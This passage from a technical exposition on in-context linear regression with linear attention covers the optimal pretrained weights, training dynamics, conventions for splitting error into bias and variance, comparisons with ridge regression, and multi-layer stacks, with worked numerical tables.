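When H = I and ψ² = 1, the matrix Γ* equals γ*I and the minimum excess risk is dγ*(d + 1 + σ²)/N, which is the earlier result. The quadratic form becomes the sum of the squared entries of Γ − Γ*, divided by γ*. For other H, the same error in Γ raises the risk more in directions where the inputs vary more.

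The theorem also shows that when H = I, the minimiser is a multiple of the identity, so considering only such matrices did not exclude it. This also follows from symmetry, without calculation. Rotating or reflecting all inputs and task vectors together leaves their distribution unchanged, so if Γ minimises the risk, OΓO^⊤ does too for every orthogonal matrix O. A unique minimiser must therefore equal OΓO^⊤ for every O, and only multiples of the identity do. *In-context classification* (2026) uses this argument for a linear attention layer trained to classify.

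Γ* is a regularised inverse of the input covariance. Along an eigenvector of H with variance λ_j, the plain inverse would multiply by 1/λ_j. Γ* multiplies by the smaller number

$$\gamma_j=\frac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_j+\operatorname{tr}H+\sigma^2/\psi^2},$$

and a fraction 1 − γ_jλ_j of the signal variance in that direction remains as error. The shrinkage is strongest where the inputs vary least, since there the interference from other directions is large compared with the signal. Ahn and colleagues point out that tr(H)/N acts as a regulariser whose strength adapts to the number of examples. Wu and colleagues describe the layer as taking a regularised Newton step. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the loss's second-derivative matrix, which for a prompt is S, and Γ* replaces S⁻¹ with a shrunken inverse of its average.

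The regularisation makes a large difference in the earlier two-dimensional example, where the inputs have variances 1 and 2 and the prompt has three noise-free examples. H⁻¹ has diagonal entries 1 and ½, while Γ* has 3/7 and 3/11. With ψ² = 1, the excess risk is 1.48 for Γ* and 3 for H⁻¹, the same as for always predicting zero. (For noise-free labels, the excess risk of H⁻¹ is (d + 1)tr(H)/N.) Γ* is best on average over prompts, but it can easily do worse than H⁻¹ on a single prompt. On the prompt in the example, H⁻¹ predicts 1.5 and Γ* predicts 0.58, when the true answer is 3.

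### The same optimum in other papers

Ahn and colleagues' formula is the boxed one with σ² = 0. The answer that Mahankali and colleagues give for noisy labels and H = I looks quite different. Their layer sums over the examples instead of averaging, and they give its optimal step size as

$$\eta=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\hat\beta_{\rm ridge}^\top X^\top\mathbf y\big]}{\mathbb E\,|X^\top\mathbf y|^2}.$$

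The ridge solution with penalty σ² is the mean of β given the prompt, so replacing the ridge solution with β leaves the numerator unchanged at Nd. The denominator is N² times the trace of H̃_N, which equals Nd(N + d + 1 + σ²). Hence η = 1/(N + d + 1 + σ²), which equals γ*/N, and the two papers' results agree wherever their assumptions overlap.

The two results differ for general H because Mahankali and colleagues give the task vectors covariance H⁻¹ instead of the identity. Rescaling the inputs to unit variance reduces their problem to the case H = I, so the optimum is γ*H⁻¹, with equal shrinkage in every direction. The optimal matrix therefore depends on the task distribution as well as the inputs.

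All of these results assume that the task vectors average to zero. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*. When the mean task vector isn't zero, a good predictor would start from it and learn only the deviation, but the layer's gradient step starts from zero. In their experiments, linear attention stays worse than a gradient step from the mean, even with many heads (parallel attention units whose outputs are summed). Replacing the zero in the query's label slot with a trained first guess closes the gap. They also state that for infinitely long prompts, no choice of weights is a stationary point of the risk. That can't be right for their noise-free setting with H = I, since Γ = I then predicts every answer exactly, whatever the mean, so the disadvantage must come from finite prompts.

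### Does training find the optimum?

The risk is convex in Γ, so gradient descent on Γ with small enough steps reaches Γ* from any starting point. But an attention layer stores v and A, and the risk is not convex in those. The pairs (v, A) and (−v, −A) give the same Γ, so if one is optimal, so is the other. Their midpoint is v = 0, A = 0, where the layer always predicts zero and the risk is higher than at either optimum. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Xie and colleagues prove that the risk remains non-convex with any number of heads.

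The midpoint is also a place where training can stall, because the gradient for v contains A as a factor and the gradient for A contains v. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's convergence theorem rules this out for a particular kind of starting point:

$$v(0)=s,\qquad A(0)=s\,\Theta\Theta^\top,\qquad \|\Theta\Theta^\top\|_F=1,\quad \Theta H\neq0,$$

with a and c at zero. Here s is a positive scale and the F marks the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of squared entries. If

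$$s^2\sqrt d\,\big\|(\Gamma^*)^{-1}\big\|_{\rm op}<2,$$

where the norm is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, then gradient flow on the noise-free population risk converges to a global minimum, at which vA^⊤ = Γ*. For H = I, d = 20 and N = 40, the condition allows any s below 0.54.

These conditions ensure that the starting risk is lower than the risk of always predicting zero. Gradient flow never raises the risk, so the weights cannot reach the stalling point. The flow also keeps v² equal to the sum of squared entries of A, so v stays away from zero. While v is not zero, the gradient for A can vanish only if the gradient for Γ does, and that happens only at Γ*.

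The theorem does not cover other random starting points. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the convergence argument to infinitely long prompts, and then to softmax attention when the prompts are long enough.

### How the weights change during training

More recent papers solve for the whole path. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, observe that the layer is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the products of the entries of u and x. For H = I, noise-free labels and a very small start, they find Γ = γ(t)I, where γ(t) follows a logistic curve:

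$$\tau\,\frac{d\gamma}{dt}=2\sqrt d\,\gamma\Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{\gamma^*}\Big).$$

The time constant τ depends on the learning rate. γ starts tiny and at first grows at a rate proportional to its value, so the loss hardly moves before it drops abruptly. Starting with a γ ten times smaller delays the drop by τ ln(10)/(2√d). The plateau comes from the factorisation, because v and A each grow at a rate that depends on the other's size. Training Γ directly would reduce the loss from the first step.

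Real transformers also keep the key and query matrices separate, and this changes the path again. Zhang, Singh and colleagues study heads whose key and query matrices have rank one, so that each head can handle one direction. The training dynamics then have 2^d stationary predictors, one for every subset of the eigenvectors of H. From a small start the model visits d + 1 of them, adding eigenvectors in order of decreasing variance. After it has learned m directions, the risk for noise-free labels and ψ² = 1 is

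$$\operatorname{tr}H-\sum_{j=1}^m\gamma_j\lambda_j^2,$$

and at m = d this is the minimum risk. In one experiment with d = 4, N = 31 and variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the formula gives plateaus at 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and a final loss of 0.14, and the simulated runs matched the predicted levels. The time to learn a direction grows as 1/λ_j², so the last one takes about sixteen times as long as the first. A model stopped on a plateau performs approximately principal component regression, which means that it uses only the m directions of largest variance. If training continues, the model with separate matrices reaches the same Γ* as the model with merged ones.

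Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, find learning in stages even with merged key and query matrices. Their labels are vectors with d entries, and their task matrices share their eigenvectors with H. The layer has a d by d matrix instead of the single number v, so each direction has its own pair of factors and follows its own logistic curve, again with a time proportional to 1/λ_j². This probably explains the contrast with the single drop above. When labels are plain numbers, all directions share one v, and learning speeds up in all of them together once v has grown. The two papers give the same final loss, apart from a factor of ½ in Mainali and Teixeira's definition.

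The order of learning also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses spectral gradient flow, an idealised version of the optimiser Muon, and finds that it makes all heads learn at the same time instead of one after another.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares task vectors drawn from a mixture of two overlapping subspaces with task vectors drawn from a single Gaussian over the combined space. The paper calls the mixture "task diversity", which here does not mean the number of task vectors. With the mixture, the model learns the shared directions slowly and then the others quickly, and training takes less time overall than with the single Gaussian. In linear attention the risk is quadratic in β, so the mixture can affect it only through its overall covariance. For example, if each subspace has 9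 dimensions and together they span 12, they share 6. With the total variance fixed at 1, the mixture has variance 1/9 in each shared direction and 1/18 in each of the others, while the single Gaussian has 1/12 in every direction. The mixture therefore has more variance in the directions that the model learns first. This could explain the shorter plateau, but it also makes "diversity" mean little more than unequal variances.

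*A Solvable Attention for Neural Scaling Laws* (Lyu, Wang and Zhu, 2025) approximately solves a different problem, in which task frequencies follow a power law, so a few tasks are common and many are rare. The loss then also falls as a power of training time. The exponent matches that of other architectures if all tasks have the same context length, but changes if context length also follows a power law.

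### Weights fitted to a finite training set

Γ* minimises an average over all possible prompts, and real training has only some of them. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the training dynamics for one given set of P noise-free prompts. They fix the value matrix at the identity and keep c, so the prediction is linear in the remaining d(d + 1) weights. Pretraining is then itself an ordinary linear regression, with one data point per prompt. If w is the list of weights, K the second-derivative matrix of the training loss and b the average of correct answer times feature vector, the solution is

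$$w(t)=e^{-Kt}w(0)+K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-Kt}\big)b.$$

With a penalty on large weights, K is invertible and w(t) tends to K⁻¹b, a ridge regression solution over the training prompts. Without a penalty, and with fewer prompts than weights, some eigenvalues of K are zero. Training does not change the weights along those directions, so the learned matrix, unlike Γ*, depends on the initialisation. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares merged and separate key and query matrices trained on finite data. Both approach the diagonal optimum for H = I when P is well above d². The separate matrices reach a lower test error when P is below d², although the two forms have the same minimum in the population problem.

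## What counts as bias and what counts as variance

Many papers divide a model's error into bias and variance, but they don't all mean the same thing by these words. Fix a task vector β and a query x, so that the noise-free answer β^⊤x is a single number. The prediction ŷ is still random, because the prompt is. If 𝔼 stands for an average over some or all of that randomness, then

$$\mathbb E(\hat y-\beta^\top x)^2=(\mathbb E\hat y-\beta^\top x)^2+\mathbb E(\hat y-\mathbb E\hat y)^2.$$

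The first term on the right is the squared bias, which most papers call the bias. It measures how far the average prediction lies from the right answer. The second term is the variance, which measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Any randomness that 𝔼 does not average over stays fixed in both terms until a final average removes it. The choice of 𝔼 changes how the total divides into bias and variance, but not the total itself.

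### Three terms

For H = I, ψ² = 1 and Γ = γI, rearranging the exact risk formula gives

$$\boxed{\;R_M(\gamma I)-\sigma^2=\underbrace{d(1-\gamma)^2}_{\text{shrinkage}}+\underbrace{\frac{\gamma^2d(d+1)}{M}}_{\text{input sampling}}+\underbrace{\frac{\gamma^2d\sigma^2}{M}}_{\text{label noise}}\;}$$

The shrinkage term, which doesn't depend on M, arises because the layer multiplies its estimate of β by a number below 1. In *Finite Sample Analysis and Bounds of Generalization Error of Gradient Descent*, Duraisamy (2024) derives the same formula for a single fixed task, with |β|² in place of the factor d in the shrinkage and sampling terms. Duraisamy calls those two terms together the systematic component of the error.

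The next table gives the formula's values for d = 20 and N = M = 40, with the best γ for each noise level. Always predicting zero gives an error of 20, the variance of the true answers.

| | σ² = 1 | σ² = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| γ* | 0.645 | 0.656 |
| Shrinkage | 2.52 | 2.37 |
| Input sampling | 4.37 | 4.51 |
| Label noise | 0.21 | 0 |
| Total (before rounding the terms) | 7.10 | 6.89 |

Removing all label noise would reduce the error by only 3%, since σ² = 1 is small next to d + 1 = 21. Doubling the test prompt to 80 examples, with the noise and the weights unchanged, would reduce the error far more, to 4.81. But the labels here are already quite accurate, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20. If σ² were 20, the total error would be 10.12, and removing the noise would cut it by about a third.

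### Averaging over the label noise alone

If 𝔼 averages only over the label noise, with the context inputs fixed, the average prediction is x^⊤ΓSβ, where S is the sample covariance of those inputs. The bias is x^⊤(ΓS − I)β, and its average square includes error from both shrinkage and input sampling. In the example with σ² = 1, the average squared bias is 6.89 and the variance is 0.21.

This convention comes from classical regression, where Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, describe fixed inputs as arguably the predominant view. Even when they let the inputs vary, they compute the bias and variance with the inputs held fixed, then average over the inputs.

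Guo and colleagues use the fixed-input convention for linear attention. Without retrieved examples, their "bias-induced error" is the sum of the shrinkage and sampling terms, and their "variance-induced error" is the label-noise term. A reader can easily miss this, because the theorem writes a plain 𝔼(ŷ), and only the proof shows that the average runs over the label noise. (Their formula for the pretrained weight also omits σ². In the example this gives 0.656 instead of 0.645 and raises the total by less than 0.01.)

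*How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (2024) also counts input-sampling error as bias. For a transformer that carries out t steps of gradient descent on rescaled inputs, the bias term contains the matrix (I − ηS)^t, where η is the step size and S is the sample covariance of the rescaled inputs.

### Averaging over the whole prompt

If 𝔼 also averages over the inputs, the mean of S is H, and the average prediction is x^⊤ΓHβ. For H = I, this is γβ^⊤x, the right answer multiplied by γ, and only the shrinkage term counts as bias. In the example, the bias falls from 6.89 to 2.52 and the variance rises from 0.21 to 4.58, although the layer, the data and the total error are the same.

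Each convention corresponds to an experiment. If we kept the 40 inputs, drew new noisy labels for them many times and averaged the predictions, the error would fall from 7.10 to 6.89, which is the fixed-input bias. If we also drew new inputs each time, the error would fall to 2.52, which is the whole-prompt bias.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, describe both conventions as common and argue for averaging over everything random. They study regression on the outputs of a random neural network layer, where the fixed-input bias grows without limit as the network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data. This is hard to reconcile with the usual idea that bias measures a model's wrong assumptions, which should matter less as the model becomes more flexible. They acknowledge one advantage of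 the fixed-input convention, that its variance is zero when there is no label noise.

Their objection applies to linear attention too. At a fixed γ, the fixed-input bias shrinks as the test prompt gets longer, even though the layer hasn't changed. The whole-prompt convention is better for a reader who takes "bias" to mean the error that more examples can't remove.

Its drawback is that its variance combines two sources, the inputs and the noise, which take some care to separate. One method is to average over one source first and measure the variation that remains. As Lin and Dobriban point out in *What Causes the Test Error?* (2020), the answer can depend on which source comes first. In the example, the total variance is 4.58. Averaging over the noise for each set of inputs leaves a variance of 4.37, so this order attributes the other 0.21 to the noise. Averaging over the inputs for each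 set of noise values leaves no variation, because each noise term multiplies an input that is as likely to be x_i as −x_i. This order would attribute the entire 4.58 to the inputs.

Both papers propose a symmetric decomposition, called analysis of variance, that separates the effect of each source alone from their joint effects. For the attention layer, the inputs alone contribute 4.37, the noise alone contributes 0, and their joint effect contributes 0.21. The label-noise error in the three-term formula is therefore an interaction between noise and inputs. Label noise alone also has zero effect in the networks of both papers.

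### Averaging over the pretraining sample

So far Γ has been a fixed matrix, but 𝔼 can also run over the pretraining prompts that determine it. Let Γ̄ be the average learned matrix over many pretraining runs. For H = I and ψ² = 1, the quadratic formula for the distance from the optimum gives an expected extra risk, on top of the minimum, of

$$\frac1{\gamma^*}\Big(\|\bar\Gamma-\Gamma^*\|_F^2+\mathbb E\|\Gamma-\bar\Gamma\|_F^2\Big).$$

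Here bias is the systematic error in the learned weights, and variance is how much those weights vary between runs. The risk of 7.10 in the example is neither, because it is the lowest risk any Γ can reach. Small errors in the weights add up. For example, if each of the 400 entries of Γ has an independent random error with standard deviation 0.05, the variance is 1.55.

Wu and colleagues also apply the two words to pretraining, but split the error according to its cause. They train Γ with one gradient step per prompt and write the final error Γ_T − Γ* as the sum of a bias, which is what remains of the initial error Γ_0 − Γ*, and a variance, which is the accumulated noise in the gradients. For a model that starts at Γ_0 = 0, the initial bias is 12.90, the difference between the risk of always predicting zero and the minimum risk. A larger initial step size reduces the bias faster but increases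 the variance.

This is an upper bound, not an exact division. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so both parts appear with a factor of 2. The bias part is also random, because how fast the starting point's influence fades depends on which prompts the model receives. The fixed-input bias is similar in that it also depends on the random inputs.

*Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) splits the error more finely. Its task vectors all lie in one subspace. The paper writes the prediction for a given prompt as an algorithmic part plus two independent noise terms from the finite pretraining set. Only one of these terms is correlated with the pretraining tasks. Both average to zero, so the errors from the three parts add up exactly to the total error. The paper derives this in the high-dimensional limit with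 the replica method, which is not rigorous. The algorithmic part is the average of label times input, projected onto the shared subspace, so its error still includes input-sampling error.

### What shrinkage trades

A layer with γ = 1 has no whole-prompt bias, but its predictions vary a lot between prompts. Lowering γ reduces the variance but adds some bias. The table shows this for d = 20, M = 40 and σ² = 1.

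| γ | Shrinkage | Input sampling | Label noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.50 | 0.50 | 11.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 6.72 | 0.32 | 7.84 |
| 0.645 | 2.52 | 4.37 | 0.21 | 7.10 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 2.63 | 0.13 | 7.75 |
| 0 | 20.00 | 0 | 0 | 20.00 |

Shrinking γ slightly below 1 always lowers the excess risk, because a small decrease δ adds only dδ² to the bias but reduces the variance by about 2δ times its value at γ = 1. At the optimum for M = N, the bias makes up a fraction 1 − γ* of the excess risk and the variance a fraction γ*. Bias is therefore 35% of the excess risk here, but 69% for prompts of 10 examples and 5% for prompts of 400.

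The same tradeoff occurs when the inputs have unequal variances. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the matrix H⁻¹ has no whole-prompt bias and a variance of 3. The optimal Γ* raises the bias to 0.74 but lowers the variance to 0.74.

Under the fixed-input convention, most of the tradeoff disappears. As γ falls from 1 to 0.656, the bias falls from 10.50 to 6.89 and the variance falls too, so shrinkage seems to improve both at once. The bias rises again only when γ falls below 0.656. Two papers could therefore disagree about whether shrinkage reduces or increases bias, and both could be right about the same layer. They could also both be right if one attributed 97% of the error to bias and the other attributed 65% of it to variance. Before comparing such results, a reader has to find out what each paper averages over.

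### A prompt with perfect labels

With σ² = 0, the fixed-input variance is exactly zero and the whole error of 6.89 is bias. The whole-prompt convention gives a bias of 2.37 and a variance of 4.51. The layer's predictions differ from one prompt to another even though every label is correct, and only the whole-prompt convention counts this difference as variance.

Pretraining variance also remains when the labels have no noise. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, the gradient noise is the gradient of a single prompt's loss at Γ*, which averages to zero over prompts. This gradient is nonzero for nearly every individual prompt because even the optimal layer makes errors on clean data.

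"Variance" can also refer to the task instead of the predictions. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides the risk into a Bayes gap and a posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the model's extra error compared with the best possible predictor, and the posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains given the prompt. The posterior variance does not depend on the model, so only a longer prompt can reduce it. In the example, 40 noise-free examples determine all 20 coefficients exactly, so the posterior variance is zero and the Bayes gap is the entire risk of 6.89.

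### An infinitely long prompt after short training prompts

On an infinitely long test prompt, the only error left for the layer trained with N = 40 and σ² = 1 is its shrinkage error of 2.52. S then equals H, so all of this error is bias under both the fixed-input and the whole-prompt conventions.

Only changing how the model is trained can lower this floor. For noise-free labels, the exact formula gives a floor of 2.37, while the 1/N² term in the bound by Zhang and colleagues is 5.51. Training on prompts of 80 examples would lower the floor to 0.86.

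Shrinkage stops helping once the prompt is long enough. At M = 40, a layer with γ = 1 has an error of 11.00, against 7.10 for the trained layer, but its error falls to zero as M grows. Setting the two errors equal shows that the γ = 1 layer has the lower error once M exceeds 2N + d + 1 + σ², which is 102 examples here.

Under some definitions, this bias is zero. In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) study the internal states of language models and measure bias as the distance between the average state after K examples and its limit as K goes to infinity. An infinite prompt therefore has zero bias, however poor the model's answers are. For the linear attention layer, the same definition would give zero bias at every M, because the average prediction γβ^⊤x does not depend on M. Bias and variance would then add up to 4.58 instead of 7.10, because bias would be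 measured from the model's own limit rather than from the right answer.

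## Comparison with ridge regression, the best possible predictor

With d = 20, N = M = 40 and σ² = 1, no linear attention layer has an excess risk below 7.10. Any method would make some error here, because 40 noisy examples don't determine 20 coefficients exactly. To judge how good the layer is, we can compare it with ridge regression, which has the lowest possible average error on Gaussian tasks.

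### Why no method does better

Under squared loss, the best prediction is the mean of the answer given everything in the prompt. Any other prediction adds its squared distance from that mean to the expected error. The noise-free answer is β^⊤x, so the task is to find the mean of β given the context examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of β at a candidate b is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{|\mathbf y-Xb|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{|b|^2}{2\psi^2}\Big)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[|\mathbf y-Xb|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\psi^2}|b|^2\Big]\Big).$$

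The square bracket is the ridge objective with penalty λ = σ²/ψ². It is quadratic in b, so the density is Gaussian and its mean lies at its peak, which is the ridge solution. The spread of the same Gaussian gives the error that remains. For a fixed set of inputs, the excess risk of ridge regression is

$$\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}\Big(H\big(X^\top X+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\psi^2}I\big)^{-1}\Big).$$

The argument does not depend on how the inputs were generated, so the result holds for each individual set of inputs, as Wu and colleagues state it. It covers every possible predictor, including deep transformers, but requires the tasks and noise to be Gaussian. If the tasks have another distribution with the same mean and covariance, ridge regression is still the best predictor that is linear in the labels, but a nonlinear predictor can do better.

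### A new inverse for every prompt

Ridge regression and linear attention differ only in the matrix that multiplies the average of label times input. Ridge regression uses (S + μ_M I)⁻¹, with μ_M = σ²/(ψ²M), while linear attention uses the fixed matrix Γ*. The extra prediction error from using a fixed matrix depends on how much the ridge matrix varies between prompts.

For H = I and large d, the eigenvalues of S lie between (1 − √(d/M))² and (1 + √(d/M))², by the Marchenko–Pastur law for the eigenvalues of random sample covariances. With d = 20 and M = 40, the range is 0.09 to 2.91. At σ² = 1 and ψ² = 1, μ_M is only 0.025. Ridge regression then multiplies by a factor between 0.34 and 9.0 in each direction, depending on how well the prompt's inputs cover that direction, while attention multiplies by 0.645 in every direction. At σ² = 20, μ_M is 0.5, the ridge factors range only from 0.29 to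 1.71, and attention's factor is 0.49. Heavy noise makes the ridge matrix depend less on the prompt, so it is easier to replace with a constant.

The same law gives a simple approximation to the excess risk of ridge regression for H = I and ψ² = 1:

$$\tfrac12\Big[\sqrt{(M-d+\sigma^2)^2+4d\sigma^2}-(M-d+\sigma^2)\Big].$$

For d = 20 and N = M = 40, the table compares the error of ridge regression with the exact errors of attention, d(d + 1 + σ²)/(N + d + 1 + σ²), and least squares, σ²d/(M − d − 1).

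| σ² | Signal-to-noise ratio | Attention | Ridge | Least squares | Attention ÷ ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 6.89 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 1 | 20 | 7.10 | 0.91 | 1.05 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.88 | 3.51 | 5.26 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 10.12 | 8.28 | 21.05 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 15.03 | 14.83 | 105.26 | 1.01 |

The approximation is slightly too low in 20 dimensions. For least squares it would give σ²d/(M − d), which is 5% below the exact value, but this doesn't affect the comparison. The avoidable share of the attention layer's error falls from almost all of it at σ² = 1 to less than half at σ² = 20. The attention layer has a lower error than least squares once σ² exceeds about 8.

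### What "nearly optimal" assumes

Wu and colleagues correctly conclude that, under their premises, the pretrained layer closely matches optimally tuned ridge regression. A reader who overlooks those premises would be surprised by the second row of the table.

Their comparison assumes Gaussian tasks and inputs, and a layer that has reached Γ* exactly. It also assumes that the signal variance ψ² tr(H) is at most a constant times σ², so that the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded. Under these conditions, with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast in M, the excess risk of ridge regression is of the order

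$$\psi^2\sum_i\min\{\mu_M,\lambda_i\},$$

where λ_i are the eigenvalues of H. A direction whose variance exceeds μ_M contributes μ_M. In a direction with less variance than that, the noise hides the signal, and all of the signal variance remains as error. For the attention layer the average excess risk is of the order

$$\psi^2\sum_i\min\{\mu_M,\lambda_i\}+\psi^2(\mu_M-\mu_N)^2\sum_i\min\Big\{\frac{\lambda_i}{\mu_N^2},\frac1{\lambda_i}\Big\}\min\Big\{\frac{\lambda_i}{\mu_M},1\Big\}.$$

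The second sum vanishes when M = N, and the two methods then have the same error up to a constant factor.

The exact formula for Γ* shows why the bound on the signal is necessary. Attention regularises with (tr H + σ²/ψ²)/N, while ridge regression uses σ²/(ψ²M). When M = N, attention's term is larger by a factor of one plus the signal-to-noise ratio, because the layer has to treat interference between coefficients as noise. If the signal is no larger than the noise, this factor is at most 2 and can be absorbed into the constants, but at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 it is 21.

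For H = I and ψ² = 1 the constant can be made explicit. The average of an inverse is at least the inverse of the average, so the excess risk of ridge regression is at least dσ²/(M + σ²). Dividing the attention formula by this gives

$$\frac{\text{attention}}{\text{ridge}}\;\le\;1+\frac{d+1}{\sigma^2}\qquad(M=N).$$

The bound is 2.05 at σ² = 20 and 22 at σ² = 1. It becomes exact for long prompts, so adding examples widens the relative gap even as both errors shrink. At σ² = 20 and N = M = 400, attention has an excess risk of 1.86, compared with 1.00 for ridge regression. "Optimal" in the theorem means that attention's error falls at the same rate as ridge regression's, but it can still be nearly twice as large.

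### Training and test prompts of different lengths

Ridge regression adjusts its penalty to each prompt's length, since μ_M shrinks as M grows. Attention keeps the shrinkage that suited its training length N. For H = I and ψ² = 1, its risk therefore exceeds that of a layer trained for length M by d(γ_N − γ_M)²/γ_M, where γ_N is γ* for training length N. The next table gives excess risks for d = 20 and σ² = 20.

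| Test examples M | Trained with N = 40 | Trained with N = M | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.12 | 16.08 | 15.62 |
| 20 | 15.12 | 13.44 | 12.36 |
| 40 | 10.12 | 10.12 | 8.28 |
| 160 | 6.37 | 4.08 | 2.46 |
| 400 | 5.62 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| infinite | 5.12 | 0 | 0 |

The layer trained on prompts of 40 examples does worse on prompts of ten examples than always predicting zero, which has an error of 20, because it shrinks the average too little for how noisy it is. On infinitely long prompts, only the error from shrinkage remains. This error is 5.12 for this layer and would be 0.17 if the training prompts had 400 examples.

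Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a layer pretrained on noise-free prompts. The labels at test may depend on the inputs in any way, including nonlinearly, as long as the inputs are Gaussian with covariance H and certain moments are finite. Let a = H⁻¹𝔼[yx] be the coefficients of the best linear predictor and Σ the covariance matrix of yx. The layer's risk is then

$$\min_b\mathbb E(b^\top x-y)^2+\frac1M\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\,\Gamma^{*2}H)+\frac1{N^2}\,a^\top\Gamma^{*2}H\,(H+\operatorname{tr}(H)I)^2\,a.$$

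The last term, the shrinkage error, is of order 1/N² because the shrinkage is of order 1/N. For y = x₁³ with H = I, d = 20 and N = 40, the best linear predictor is 3x₁, with an error of 6, and the layer's error on an infinitely long prompt is 7.07.

For noise-free linear tasks with ψ² = 1, this formula leads to the bound in 1/M and 1/N² given earlier for H = I. For general H, Zhang and colleagues guarantee an error of at most η + ε once M is at least (d + 1)tr(H)/ε, with

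$$\eta=\frac{(1+2d+d^2\kappa)\operatorname{tr}(H)}{N^2},$$

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of H. A large κ makes this guarantee weak, and the reason is visible in Wu and colleagues' second sum. For M → ∞ the whole expression becomes ψ²Σ min{λ_i, μ_N²/λ_i}. Only directions with variance above μ_N contribute terms of order 1/N², and the rest contribute all their variance. If there are very many directions with variances λ_i = i⁻², the sum falls only as N^(−1/2).

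### Three input spectra

Wu and colleagues work out three examples in which test prompts are shorter than training prompts by at least a constant factor, and the total input variance, ψ² and σ² are all of order one. All entries omit constant factors.

| Eigenvalues of H | Ridge | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1/s in s directions, otherwise zero | min{1, s/M} | min{1, s/M}, if s < M or s > N²/M |
| i^(−a), with a > 1 | M^(1/a)/M | N^(1/a)/M |
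| 2^(−i) | log M/M | log N/M |

The last two rows have a common explanation. A method tuned for M examples fits only the directions with variance above about 1/M. There are M^(1/a) of these for the polynomial spectrum and log₂ M for the exponential one, and each adds an error of about 1/M. The attention layer is tuned for N examples, so it fits N^(1/a) or log₂ N directions with only M examples to average out the noise. For a = 2 and training prompts a hundred times as long as the test prompt, its error is about ten times that of ridge regression. For the exponential spectrum with N = 10,000 and M = 100, its error is only twice that of ridge regression.

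For the uniform spectrum, the table leaves out values of s between M and N²/M, where attention does badly. Wu and colleagues' general formula gives attention an error of order s/M for s up to N, and of order N²/(sM) for larger s. At s = N, this error is N/M times that of ridge regression, and ridge regression itself does no better than predicting zero in this range.

### More layers

A single layer can't invert S, but a stack of layers can approximate the inverse with a power series. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analyse L linear attention layers that share their weights. If u is the average of label times input and G is the step matrix of each layer, their predictor is

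$$\hat y=x^\top G\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}(I-SG)^\ell\,u.$$

With one layer, this is the familiar formula with Γ = G. As L grows, the matrix in front of u tends to S⁻¹ if S is invertible and the steps are small enough. With noise-free labels, the error in β after L layers is (I − GS)^L β, so each layer multiplies the error by I − GS.

For H = I, training leads to G = gI, and Bordelon and colleagues obtain the exact error in the limit of large d and M with a fixed ratio α = M/d. The error, as a fraction of the signal variance, is the average of (1 − gλ)^(2L) over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution of λ, minimised over g. With one layer, it is 1/(1 + α). (The paper prints the square of this, which disagrees with its own formula.) With infinitely many layers, it is 1 − α for α below 1 and zero for α above 1, the same as for ridge regression without noise.

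Setting the derivative to zero gives the best step, g = α/(1 + α), for every L, because the Marchenko–Pastur density times λ is symmetric about 1 + 1/α. Without noise, a deep stack should therefore repeat the best single layer. For α = 2, the error falls from 33% of the signal variance after one layer to 19% after two, 12% after three and 1.7% after ten.

Label noise changes this, because repeated steps also fit the noise. The following excess risks are for d = 20, M = 40 and the same step g = 2/3, again in the large-d approximation. (This is why one layer at σ² = 1 gives 6.89 here and not 7.10.)

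| Layers | σ² = 1 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.89 | 11.11 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 9.14 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 10.23 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 14.81 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 17.98 |
| Ridge regression | 0.91 | 8.28 |

Adding layers closes nearly all of the gap with ridge regression when σ² = 1. When σ² = 20, the second layer helps, but later layers increase the error unless the steps are smaller. Bordelon and colleagues also find that noise lowers the best step size, which has the same effect as stopping gradient descent early.

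Depth matters most when the prompt has about as many examples as dimensions. If M/d tends to infinity while the covariance H stays the same in every prompt, S equals H and one layer can store the inverse of H. Bordelon and colleagues show that more layers do not help in this case. When the covariance changes from prompt to prompt, no single stored matrix fits every prompt, so depth helps even with infinitely many examples. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) describes a similar role for depth in softmax attention. In its long-prompt limit, one layer computes the average of label times input without the inverse covariance, and stacked layers supply that inverse by taking further gradient steps.

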